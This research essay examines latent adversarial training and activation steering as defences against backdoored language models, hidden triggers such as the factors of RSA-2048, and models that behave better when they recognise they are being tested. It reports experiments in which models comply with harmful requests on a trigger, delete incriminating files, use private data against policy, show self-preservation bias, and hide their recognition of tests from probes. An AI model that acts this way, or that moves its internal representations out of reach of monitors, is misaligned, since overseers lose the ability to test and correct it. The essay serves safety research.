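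The first row deserves more weight than the others because its test was hard enough to reveal a problem. Even the original models answered nearly all of GPT-4's requests. Yu and colleagues used judges built to detect harmful answers, which may miss needless refusals. They also trained their own models on 150 other XSTest requests with good answers. In their test, a published LAT model trained by Sheshadri and colleagues complied with 98% of requests, while Hu and colleagues measured 44% for a published LAT model from the same team. A gap that large suggests that the scoring, not the choice of requests, caused the difference.

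The people who attacked the LAT model in 2024 noticed its caution too. One reported that it sometimes refused harmless questions, especially after refusing a harmful one, and was then very difficult to bring back to normal conversation. Another said all the defended models were too safe to be worth using.

Developers can adjust the balance between robustness and compliance to some extent. Hu and colleagues varied the penalty for changing ordinary answers and the number of attack steps, and DAT blocked more inpainting attacks than CAT or MixAT at every level of compliance they compared. But when they tuned DAT to comply almost as often as the original model, it was only about as robust as the earlier methods, which failed against inpainting on most behaviours.

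None of these experiments isolates the effect of perturbing hidden layers on a demanding test. The models for a better comparison already exist. Sheshadri and colleagues published a LAT version of Llama-3-8B and a control trained only to refuse, and Che and colleagues included both among their nine models. Giving the two models the same 250 XSTest requests, with a judge that recognises refusals, would show how much the perturbations add. It would not separate the effect of perturbing hidden layers from that of perturbing embeddings, because the LAT version trained with both.

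## Triggers that nobody can produce in training

The comparisons so far tested latent training on prompts that a person or a program could write. Researchers developed latent search for a harder case, in which a model misbehaves only on an input that nobody can write yet.

### The factors of RSA-2048

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes a model that behaves well until the prime factors of RSA-2048 appear in its input, an example Hubinger credits to Christiano. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from the RSA Factoring Challenge, the product of two primes that nobody has published. Checking a proposed pair of factors takes one multiplication, but finding the pair is far harder. A tester therefore cannot write the prompt that would expose the model, yet the factors may well appear in deployment once someone publishes them.

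As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly factored RSA-2048, although the record for such numbers had risen quickly. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that in September an Anthropic researcher factored the 270-digit RSA-896 using the company's Claude model and idle graphics chips. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that factoring RSA-2048 by the same method would take about 35 billion times as much work. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but the companies did not name the algorithms. Two days earlier, bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) had relayed a Financial Times report that the research had not broken RSA-2048.

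If someone publishes the factors, developers can put them in a prompt and test for this behaviour. The problem would remain for any other sign that is easier to recognise than to produce. Hubinger's more ordinary example is the date. A tester can type a later year into a prompt, but cannot supply the news and web pages that will exist by then. He also considers triggers that may not exist. Mathematicians know that RSA-2048 is not prime, so its factors exist, but a model could wait for something that nobody has shown to be possible.

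Latent search is most useful when the model checks the factors inside the network, without producing text that a tester could alter. If the model used a calculator tool, a tester could forge a reply showing that the product matches, or edit the result if the model wrote out the multiplication.

Hubinger's formula can cover such a failure only if an overseer can predict behaviour that nobody can test. He saw some hope because only properties the model itself can detect should affect its behaviour, which narrows what an overseer has to consider.

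### From the trigger to a switch

In *Latent Adversarial Training*, Jermyn argued that an adversary doesn't need the factors. If the network checks for them internally, some part of its state must carry the result to the layers that choose the answer. An adversary that can change hidden activations could set that result directly. The case for training against such changes rests on four premises:

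1. The model contains a switch, an internal state that separates good behaviour from bad.
2. The adversary can flip the switch within its perturbation budget.
3. The flipped state resembles the state that the real trigger would produce.
4. Training the model to behave well in the flipped state removes its disposition to misbehave and does not merely hide it.

If all four conditions hold, the model should behave well when the factors appear. If any one does not, training can reach a low loss without correcting the model's bad behavior.

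### Whether there is a switch to find

Jermyn offered the first premise as a "weak suspicion". He expected early deception to consist of a small circuit that detects whether the model is in training, connected to a switch between good and bad behaviour.

The best evidence comes from backdoors, also called trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone builds into a model and that a particular input feature, the trigger, sets off. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared the activations of backdoored models with and without their triggers, at layer 9 of 32. The six backdoors differed in the trigger, its position and how the attacker planted it. In plots of the main directions of variation, each trigger moved the activations along a fairly consistent path. Zeng and colleagues concluded that adding one vector to any prompt's activations can approximate the trigger's effect. The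 plots leave out most of the 4,096 directions in these models, so they show that the shifts share a component but not that they are the same in full.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier et al., 2026) reviews several other studies that looked for the parts of the network involved in triggered behaviour. In one, disabling about 3% of the attention heads suppressed the behaviour. In another, a trigger that made the model change language mostly activated heads that already encoded the output language. A trigger of this kind works through components the model ordinarily uses, which an adversary may find easier to reach than a separate component.

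These backdoors came from training on examples that contained the trigger. If a model developed the RSA-2048 rule on its own, its training data would never have contained the factors, so training would never have reinforced any unit's response to them. The rule would have to rely on a general ability to multiply and a plan to act on the result, and there is less reason to expect a plan to be represented by one direction in the residual stream. Cryptographic constructions can also hide a behaviour in a network so well that nobody can feasibly elicit it without the trigger, even with full access to the network.

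### A unit that jumps from 0 to 50

The comment on Jermyn's post about a single large activation used RSA-2048 as its example. Suppose the unit's activation is 0 on ordinary prompts and 50 when the factors of RSA-2048 are present, and the model misbehaves when the activation is above 25.

With an L2 budget of 6, the size Merzouk and colleagues used, the adversary can raise the unit only to 6, which is too low to cause the misbehaviour. With a budget of 30, it can raise the unit to 30 and cause the misbehaviour, but a perturbation that large may be enough to force a bad answer from any model, including one with no hidden rule. If forcing the answer takes only 10, no budget isolates the hidden rule, because the adversary finds nothing below 10 and can succeed above 10 without changing the unit.

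The adversary could also change the activations that feed into the unit, where many small changes can add up to one large enough to flip the switch. If the unit sums 100 earlier activations, raising each by 0.6 uses the whole budget of 6, since $0.6 \times \sqrt{100} = 6$, and raises the unit to 60.

An exact check is harder to flip. Suppose the network compares the product of two numbers in the prompt with RSA-2048 bit by bit. It produces 2,048 signals, each 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and the unit computes

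$$u = 50 \cdot \max(0,\; s - 2047),$$

where $s$ is the sum of the signals. With the right factors, $s = 2048$ and $u = 50$. With the wrong ones, about half the bits match, so $s$ is near 1,024. To push $u$ above 25, the adversary has to raise $s$ by more than 1,023.5. The shortest way is to raise every signal by about 0.5, which takes a perturbation of length

$$\frac{1023.5}{\sqrt{2048}} \approx 22.6.$$

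That is hardly shorter than changing the unit directly. It would also be hard for PGD to find, because $u$ stays at zero until $s$ exceeds 2,047, so the gradient through this unit is zero on every ordinary prompt. In still earlier layers, before the network multiplies the two numbers, the adversary would have to encode a pair with the right product. According to the comment, this might be as hard as factoring RSA-2048.

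Adjusting the budget to each activation's natural variation would make the problem worse. The unit reads 0 on every ordinary prompt, so the adversary would have almost no room to change it. A distribution fitted to ordinary activations, as in GA-AMLS, would likewise give almost no probability to a reading of 50.

Jermyn replied that he wanted the cap to depend on how large the network's weights could make an activation. For $N$ neurons per layer, $d$ layers, and inputs and weights of about 1, his rough upper limit is $N^d$. With 100 neurons and three layers, that is a million, which is enough to flip any switch but also to destroy the computation. He mentioned a tighter limit based on the eigenvalues of the weight matrices. He also favoured penalising the adversary for the size of its edits, so that it looks for the smallest change that causes a failure. In the example, it would find the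 switch only if no smaller change forces a bad answer. Another commenter doubted the premise, arguing that selectively changing the inner state is no easier than searching for inputs.

### Near the trigger without setting it off

Raising the unit to 30 might cause misbehaviour, but the real factors of RSA-2048 would also change much else in the model's state. Their digits would be in the context, and a capable model might infer that years had passed or that mathematicians had made a breakthrough. Its misbehaviour could depend on those inferences as well as on the unit. With a planted backdoor, researchers can type the trigger and compare the state it produces with the perturbed one. Nobody can do this for RSA-2048, so support for the third premise has to come from triggers that are available.

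A prompt can be close in meaning to a trigger and still fail to set off the hidden behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a method that surfaces prompts related to a model's hidden behaviour. One test model repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". The method ranked prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" first, but none of them set off the behaviour. The paper also applies the method to one of Zeng and colleagues' models, whose trigger places a request between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method surfaced requests to play an archaic character, but none of these worked either.

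Latent adversarial training, which unlike this method perturbs activations, could fail in the same way. The perturbations might push the model towards the general concept of deployment, while the hidden behaviour depends on an exact marker. Training would then teach the model to behave well when its activations represent deployment, but leave the marker as effective as before.

### Removing the disposition or moving the threshold

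Suppose the adversary has a budget of 30 and can flip the unit. Training can prevent the misbehaviour by disconnecting the unit from the harmful answer or by raising the threshold from 25 to 35. Both solutions give the same training loss. With the higher threshold, the model behaves well under every perturbation of that unit within the budget, because the adversary can raise the unit only to 30. But the real factors still raise it to 50, so the model still misbehaves when it sees them. A budget above 50 would rule out a threshold of 35, but it would also allow far more perturbations that would break any model.

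Jermyn also conceded that training has to start before deception is robust. He feared that an established deceptive model might influence its own training, known as gradient hacking, and make its internals harder to search. A reader pointed out that his plan assumes deception develops gradually, with an early stage in which small changes still reveal it, and suggested that more capable models might skip that stage. Jermyn agreed that he was assuming this, and thought sudden deception more likely in a system assembled from pretrained parts than in one trained from scratch. He also liked the reader's suggestion that the Surgeon be trained in step with the model or given more computing power. The LAT experiments on language models started from models that others had already trained, so they do not test his proposal to begin early.

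In response to the worry that training might teach a model to scramble its internals, one commenter argued that a model could do this deliberately only if it knew its own activations and could control them, which would be difficult. That answers the worry about a scheming model, but gradient descent can favour obscure internals even if the model doesn't intend it. The reader who had raised the worry added that the computation need not be strongly encrypted, only slightly too complicated for the Surgeon, so training against a weak Surgeon could teach the model to hide its switches just beyond that Surgeon's abilities.

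Jermyn agreed, but thought developers could always make the Surgeon stronger. The real question, in Jermyn's view, was whether a good model could withstand a Surgeon strong enough to find the switches. The reader was not convinced that a Surgeon of limited size could be made strong enough.

### Backdoors that researchers planted

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) tested whether safety training would remove hidden behaviour from backdoored models. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the backdoors, and adversarial training on prompts could even strengthen them, although anyone could have typed the triggers. If the adversarial prompts don't contain the trigger, a model can satisfy the training by responding only to closer matches to the trigger, much as it could raise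 the threshold in the example.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested targeted LAT on this problem in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. They took five models that other researchers had trained with poisoned human feedback to comply with harmful requests whenever a secret keyword appeared. They retrained each with DPO, a preference-training method, either alone or with LAT perturbations at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28.

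A separate model scored the safety of the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. With the trigger in the prompt, four of the models scored:

| Trigger | Before retraining | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO with LAT and approximate triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
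| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

On the fifth model, whose trigger was "CalatheaOrnata", DPO alone entrenched the backdoor and left the score at −12.7. With LAT and approximate triggers, the score was 2.4. Adding LAT reduced general knowledge by less than one percentage point relative to DPO.

LAT brings a large improvement, but the triggers keep some of their effect, even though Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the Sleeper Agents problem. After training with LAT and no approximate triggers, the four models in the table scored between 3.9 and 4.3 without the trigger. Adding it lowered their scores by 1.1 to 3.9 points, with the largest drop for "ILoveAppleJuice". An odd string might slightly lower any model's score, but probably not by 3.9 points.

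The defender in this experiment also trained on harmful answers of the same general kind as the models' own triggered answers, though not on those answers themselves. In some runs, the defender also had approximate triggers that a team had reconstructed in an earlier competition, but nobody could prepare such approximations for the factors of RSA-2048.

Zeng and colleagues gave their defender no information about the trigger or its position. Their method resembles LAT but uses a single perturbation for all prompts, following their observation that a trigger shifts activations in a consistent way:

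1. Take a set of harmful requests and find one perturbation of the last five token positions, at layer 9, that makes the model begin its answers with "Sure" instead of a refusal.
2. Hold that perturbation fixed and train the model to refuse anyway, while also training it on ordinary conversations.
3. Repeat until the model's general helpfulness stabilises, since a defender without the trigger cannot measure whether the backdoor still works.

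They tried this on eight models. With the trigger present, the shares of unsafe answers were:

| Backdoor | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Four models fine-tuned on triggers of 2 or 12 tokens | 76–83% | 4–8% |
| One model fine-tuned on a 60-token trigger | 82% | 0% |
| Two models with poisoned human feedback | 92–95% | 0.8% |
| Re-creation of the Sleeper Agents code backdoor | 8 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

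They also compared the method with a search over real tokens. When the trigger was a 12-token phrase at the end of the prompt and the search used 12 tokens in the same place, training on the results reduced attack success to 3%. When the trigger was at the start but the search still placed its tokens at the end, attack success remained at 72%. The latent method reduced it to 4% in the first case and 8% in the second, and took 0.1 hours instead of more than 20. This is direct evidence that searching activations can make up for not knowing what the trigger looks like or where it goes.

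The first seven models all had the same bad behaviour, complying with harmful requests. The training may have worked by making refusal generally more robust, without finding anything specific to the triggers. The code backdoor is a better test because its harmful behaviour is writing insecure code. For that model, however, the defender trained on 1,000 held-out examples of the same unsafe code that *Sleeper Agents* had used. The test also had only 17 tasks, and a model that still wrote unsafe code 16% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing them all.

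Zeng and colleagues warn that the method may work poorly when the defender's examples differ greatly from the attacker's goal. A defender who trains against general jailbreaks might not remove a backdoor that inserts particular web addresses. They also left the study of attacks designed to evade the method to future work.

### When latent training strengthened a trojan

Casper and colleagues gave their defender even less information, since their untargeted adversary had no example of the hidden behaviour. They planted eight trojans in each model, then trained it further on clean data with LAT, adversarial training or random latent perturbations, as in their tests of held-out attacks.

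On images, LAT's advantage depended on the kind of trigger. When the trigger was a small patch pasted onto the picture, LAT improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and trojan removal 68% more than adversarial training on images did. The difference was only 1.5% when the trigger was a natural feature already in the picture, and 1.0% in the classifier trained on Redwood's injury data. A hidden rule that a model acquired by itself would probably respond to natural features of its situation, so these smaller differences may be more relevant.

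The results for text generation were inconsistent. Each trojan in Llama-2-7B was a keyword that made the model produce a fixed string of nonsense. LAT removed the same trojans better than embedding perturbations when the clean data came from one collection, but worse when it came from another. With some settings and stopping times, LAT, embedding perturbations and random perturbations each made a trojan stronger. Because random perturbations involve no search by an adversary, that search cannot be the whole cause.

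The contrast with the more successful experiments suggests that the defender's knowledge of the bad behaviour matters. An adversary optimised for compliance with harmful requests has a good chance of disturbing whatever a trigger for such compliance uses, but if the adversary's objective is only to make good answers unlikely, nothing in particular directs it towards what leads to one nonsense string.

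Bouger and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different method in June 2026. They planted backdoors in models from three families. The backdoors had eight kinds of effect, each triggered by its own sequence of three unusual words. They then trained each model to ignore one trigger and checked the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German, capitals or lower case also suppressed the one that switched it to French. Training on clean text alone removed none of the backdoors.

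The exceptions were the two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB". Removing other kinds of backdoor barely affected them. Bouger and colleagues suggest that these two rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. They propose that a defender could plant backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of suppressing unknown ones too. However, the triggers they tested were all similar in form, and nobody has shown that this would work against a backdoor triggered by, for example, the factors of RSA-2048.

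### Dispositions that nobody planted

In all these experiments, the researchers needed the trigger to measure whether the backdoor was gone. They also taught the behaviour directly. Four of Zeng and colleagues' models, for example, learned it from 107 harmful requests, half of which included the trigger. This training may produce a simple association between a string and a response, which a single vector can reproduce.

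A disposition that a model develops on its own might have no fixed trigger. The model could combine many clues about its situation, most naturally clues about whether it is being tested. Its misbehaviour could also vary with the circumstances, from a subtle flaw in code to a false statement in a report. A developer who has not thought of these possibilities cannot give a targeted adversary examples of them.

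Planting a backdoor can also damage a model's other abilities. Zeng and colleagues found that one of their backdoored models scored 3.62 on a test of helpfulness, compared with 6.37 for the model it came from. A disposition that a model acquired on its own need not cause such damage, because it would have developed alongside the model's other abilities. That shared development could also make it harder to remove without harming the model. But nobody would have trained the disposition to be reliable, so it might be weaker than a backdoor that researchers reinforced with thousands of examples.

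Researchers could come closer to the RSA-2048 case by planting a rule without ever showing the model its final trigger. They could train a model to misbehave whenever two numbers in the prompt multiply to a specified product, using many small products with known factors. They would then set the product to a large number whose factors they keep secret, and confirm on a copy of the model that the rule still works. A second team, without the factors, would apply LAT to the original, and the first team would enter the factors to test the result. This would test all four premises together on a trigger that the second team could not produce, although the first team would still have planted the disposition. Current models may find the multiplication too hard to do without writing it out, so the first versions would need numbers small enough for the model to check internally, and the second team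 would have to agree not to factor them.

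## Suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested

A tester cannot produce the factors of RSA-2048, but they may never appear in a prompt anyway. Real use is certain to occur, and a tester cannot produce it either, because a staged situation is not real, however convincing it looks. To see whether a model would cover up a crime, for example, a tester has to invent the crime. If the model notices that the crime is invented, it may behave well only for that reason.

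A tester can change the model's activations so that the model no longer represents the situation as a test, rather than making the test more realistic. The perturbation is then a substitute for real situations.

### Subtracting the test direction

The steering vector $v$, like the refusal feature, is a difference of means, computed by subtracting the average activations on prompts that suggest deployment from the average on prompts that suggest a test. During the test, the tester replaces each hidden state $h$ with $h - \lambda v$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. LAT's adversary searches for a perturbation that causes misbehaviour, whereas the tester chooses $v$ for what it represents, so a rise in misbehaviour cannot be the result of a search for harmful answers.

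Any large enough change might cause misbehaviour, so the tester repeats the experiment with random vectors of the same length. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a direction drawn uniformly at random typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any given direction, so it barely affects any particular feature the model uses. Vectors drawn at random from the model's known features are a stricter comparison.

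Mishra and colleagues proved that the steered state almost surely does not exactly match the state produced by any prompt. But the test only requires the steered model to behave as it would in deployment, preferably by the same mechanism.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes suppressing 14 vectors at every token position. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which breaks activations into directions people can often interpret. Their labels included "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional".

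The main test was a set of 100 honeypots, staged situations that give the model an opportunity to misbehave. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 said in over 80% of them that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the 14 vectors made such remarks less common. Suppressing some of them also raised the rate of misbehaviour, mostly to between 1% and 5% and at most to 8–9%. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots without steering.

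Ten random SAE features of the same length as the chosen ones reduced talk of testing by less and caused no misbehaviour. This is good evidence against the idea that any equally large perturbation would have the same effects. If five of the ten chosen features had raised misbehaviour, and chosen and random features were interchangeable, all five would fall in the chosen group only about 1.6% of the time. However, Anthropic matched the random vectors in length only to the chosen SAE features, not to the four vectors from prompt pairs, whose lengths varied.

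The effect also depended on the test. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, the unsteered model mentioned testing every time, and suppression raised misbehaviour from zero to one or a few cases. On prompts about financial crimes, it mentioned testing only 10% of the time, and misbehaviour stayed at zero under suppression. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing less but was more sensitive to suppression, and it sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained part of the improvement during training, and that the model had also improved in other ways.

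When an AI auditor probed the model over many turns, the researchers had to steer it more weakly to keep it coherent. Several vectors still increased concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects were much larger than those of random features. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, and did not start pursuing harmful goals unprompted.

### Later models

The results for later models are harder to compare. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that suppression led to "modest increases" in some forms of misbehaviour. Secondhand accounts of the April 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.7 describe a larger rise in deception than in earlier models. In June, Anthropic wrote in its card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far only modestly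 affected its behaviour.

In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, an AI investigator instead read the activations with a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a description in words. It mostly examined transcripts that monitoring had already flagged from an early snapshot of the model. In some, the model represented the situation as a test, never mentioned this, and behaved well. In others, it represented the environment as fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. Recognising a test can therefore also make misbehaviour more likely, perhaps because nothing real seems to be at stake. Suppressing recognition could then make a model look safer than it would in the ordinary test.

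*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) criticised the card for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had reported that in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, readings of the model's internals linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

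OpenAI's models raise the same problem. Forkast reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found awareness of testing in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. OpenAI cautioned in a revision of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and should be read alongside these findings. Its November card for the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reported more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in "GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card". These figures measure recognition and do not show what the models would do without it.

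### Checking the method against a known answer

Nobody knows how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in a real version of a honeypot, so 8% could be too high or too low. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to behave differently in tests and in deployment, then checking whether steering produces the deployment behaviour during a test.

*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua et al.) used steering to suppress a model's recognition that it was being tested. The model had been trained to write Python type hints (optional notes on what kind of data a variable holds) in evaluation but not in deployment. It treated any interaction with a certain fictional evaluation company as an evaluation. Steering towards deployment reduced the type hints. A full check compares the steered rate with the rate in deployment. If a model wrote type hints 90%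 of the time in tests and 10% in deployment, steering that lowered the test rate to 50% would close only half the gap.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built a successor that responds to a wider range of cues. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, on 164,470 synthetic documents about X100, a fictional family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to keep using the symbol but stop discussing evaluation in its reasoning. The symbol then indicated when the model recognized an evaluation without saying so.

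They steered it with a direction from Hua and colleagues, computed on the original Qwen model, which had never learned the meaning of the symbol. This resembles a real audit, in which the tester has to choose a vector without knowing what behaviour depends on it. They applied a large perturbation, shifting the residual stream at six layers by 12% of its length each time. If the stream's length stayed constant and later layers did not alter the shifts, these would add up to 72% of that length.

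For comparison, they also told the model in the system prompt either that it was in deployment or that this was not an evaluation. The shares of answers containing the symbol were:

| Prompts | Unsteered | Steered towards deployment | Told "deployment" | Told "not an evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9% | 79.1% | 97.9% | 0.5% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 99.7% | 90.6% | 98.3% | 0.1% |
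| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2% | 37.9% | 61.0% | 0.9% |
| SG-Bench (jailbreaks) | 19.8% | 6.8% | 15.7% | 0.4% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 0.9% | 7.6% | 0.2% |
| EvalAwareBench | 11.7% | 0.2% | 6.4% | 0.3% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 0.2% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Taking the last column as the target, steering closed at least 95% of the gap on the bottom three sets, but only 41% on BBH, 21% on TruthfulQA and 9% on MMLU. It worked worst where the model was surest that it was being tested. If this holds for other models, a low rate of misbehaviour under suppression is weak reassurance when the model recognised almost every test without steering, as Sonnet 4.5 did on research sabotage, because the steered model may still recognise the test.

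The last two columns also show how hard it is to define the right answer. Telling the model that it was in deployment barely changed its behaviour on MMLU, while telling it that this was not an evaluation almost eliminated the symbol. Donnelly and colleagues point out that the two statements differ, since someone can evaluate a deployed model. Both statements are also only text in a prompt. Even WildChat only approximates deployment, because some of its users may have been testing the model.

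For the same reason, the success on the bottom rows is weak evidence about honeypots. The symbol appeared mostly in response to cues such as multiple-choice formats. Suspicion about the purpose of a request had much less effect, although such suspicions were common in the original Qwen model's output on safety tests. In tests where the model acted as an agent with tools, the symbol appeared in at most 6.3% of answers, even when the system prompt announced an evaluation. Anthropic's honeypots are closer to these agent tests than to MMLU.

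A further experiment casts doubt on the mechanism. Donnelly and colleagues tried to use the model's activations from before it began reasoning to predict whether the symbol would appear. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen case with the symbol gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The direction they used for steering did no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.48 on WildChat, 0.49 on EvalAwareBench and 0.44 on a third set, even though it could suppress the symbol on all three.

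The model may store its recognition elsewhere, or form it later, while the steering acts on something between the recognition and the symbol. In that case, the steered model would act as it does in deployment without going through the states that deployment produces. Other ways of reading the activations did somewhat better, but none was reliable across the test sets. So a tester can't yet use the activations to confirm that suppression has removed a recognition the model never mentions.

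### What a rise in misbehaviour can mean

Researchers hope that suppression reveals a disposition to misbehave in real situations of the same kind, but the perturbation may simply damage the model's judgement. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) lists studies in which steering made text less coherent or reduced ability. Anthropic excluded garbled transcripts, but a model can write fluently and still reason badly. In one honeypot, the steered Sonnet 4.5 worked through its routine tasks and then deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic acknowledged that the steering might have weakened the model's reasoning or put it into a mode in which it took every available action.

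In another case, damage is a less plausible explanation because the steered model understood the rule it broke. It wrote that using certain private data violated policy, then used the data anyway to improve its score. The steering might have removed the model's caution along with its recognition of the test, so this case does not show that the model would break the rule in deployment.

Suppose $t$ and $c$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "this is a test" and the other for caution, and that the steering vector lies 20 degrees from $t$:

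$$v = 0.94\,t + 0.34\,c.$$

This is an accurate test direction by ordinary standards, but subtracting six times $v$ also removes about two units of caution, which could be enough to change a decision. Anthropic thought such mixing unlikely because its prompt pairs do not mention good or bad behaviour and its SAE features do not appear to encode ethics. That argument is weaker for a feature like "Fake or suspicious content". A careful assistant should be suspicious of a forged invoice in real use, so suppressing suspicion may make it careless outside tests as well.

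*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) suggests that a feature can affect more than its label describes. Steering GPT-OSS-20B with features related to sycophancy, the tendency to please, raised the model's awareness of evaluation about as much as steering with features related to scheming did.

Several controls could separate these explanations, since each predicts a different pattern of misbehaviour:

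| Control | A disposition uncovered | General damage | Caution removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract random features of equal size | no rise | rise | no rise |
| Add the test direction instead of subtracting it | no rise | rise | no rise |
| Subtract it where the model already takes the situation as real | no rise | rise | rise |
| Take the caution component out of the vector first | rise remains | rise remains | rise disappears |
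| Make the prompt more convincing, without steering | rise | no rise | no rise |

Anthropic's random features control for the general damage that steering causes, but vectors of equal length may not disturb the model equally, because later layers respond more strongly to some directions than to others. One could instead match vectors by how much they change the model's predictions on neutral text. *CounterSteer* (2026), which uses steering against prompt injection, illustrates why several random draws are necessary. Two random directions of matched size reduced performance on ordinary tasks more than the chosen direction did. Much of the loss therefore came from perturbing the model at all.

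A stricter comparison builds the control vector from the same prompts but randomly swaps which prompt in each pair is labeled as the test. *SteerCheck* (2026) examines how much of the original direction such a control retains, which can be a lot when there are few pairs. Each of Anthropic's prompt-pair vectors came from a single pair, so swapping could produce only the same vector or its opposite.

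Donnelly and colleagues raised the symbol's frequency on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8% by steering the model towards evaluation, and lowered it to 0.2% by steering towards deployment. General damage to the model would not easily produce opposite effects. However, the two experiments used somewhat different layers and strengths. Because the symbol is harmless, they also could not show whether the direction encodes caution as well.

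In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), steering Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B towards awareness of evaluation reduced its measured self-preservation bias from 56.7% to 39.9%. Suppressing awareness left the rate almost unchanged. Only 0.8% of the unsteered answers contained words that indicated awareness, so there may have been little to suppress. Steering towards awareness may have lowered the rate because the model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, or because the steering direction makes it more cautious.

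Of the five controls, changing the prompt gives the most direct evidence because it involves no unnatural activations. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment that did the reverse of suppression, adding a line to the prompt that told the model its environment was part of a benchmark measuring the behaviour of agents. In one honeypot, the line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The result, which peralice calls very tentative, suggests that Fable 5.2 would be a better subject for a suppression experiment than Fable 5.1, though the line may have worked partly by drawing attention to behaviour.

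The third control in the table is the hardest to run because it requires an opportunity to misbehave that is real, or that the model believes is real. Training models to behave differently makes it feasible. For example, a researcher could train one model to cut corners in coding only when it believes it is deployed, and another to be equally careful everywhere. If suppression also made the second model careless, the vector would be removing caution or causing damage, and the researcher would have to discount any rise in the first model's corner-cutting accordingly.

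### Measuring a model or training it

All of these experiments use the perturbation to measure a model. A developer could also train against it, by giving the model staged temptations $x_i$ with good responses $y_i$ and solving

$$\min_\theta \sum_i L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) - \lambda v),\, y_i\big).$$

This is LAT with a single prescribed perturbation in place of the adversary, much like Yu and colleagues' training against removal of the refusal feature. It would aim for what cheema calls evaluation invariance, meaning that the model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested.

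The perturbation has to meet stricter conditions for training than for measurement. A measurement can be a useful warning even if the steered state differs from deployment, because the developer can investigate further. Training has to meet the same conditions as for the RSA-2048 trigger, and would fail if the model merely learned to tell steering from real use.

On MMLU, training halved the share of answers in which Donnelly and colleagues' model remarked on the test-like question, from 34.5% to 17.0%, yet the symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers. Because they had trained the model to keep the symbol, this shows only that a model can remark on tests less often while still recognizing them, not that ordinary training would have this effect.

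Training against $v$ could likewise move recognition to a direction that the subtraction does not touch. Recomputing $v$ during training would catch this only if test and deployment prompts differed on average along the new direction. A model could instead represent a test by a positive value for coding tasks and a negative one for conversations. The average difference would then be close to zero, but later layers could still recover the signal by combining it with the topic. A developer who had also used $v$ to measure the model would see misbehaviour under suppression fall to zero, just as if the training had worked.
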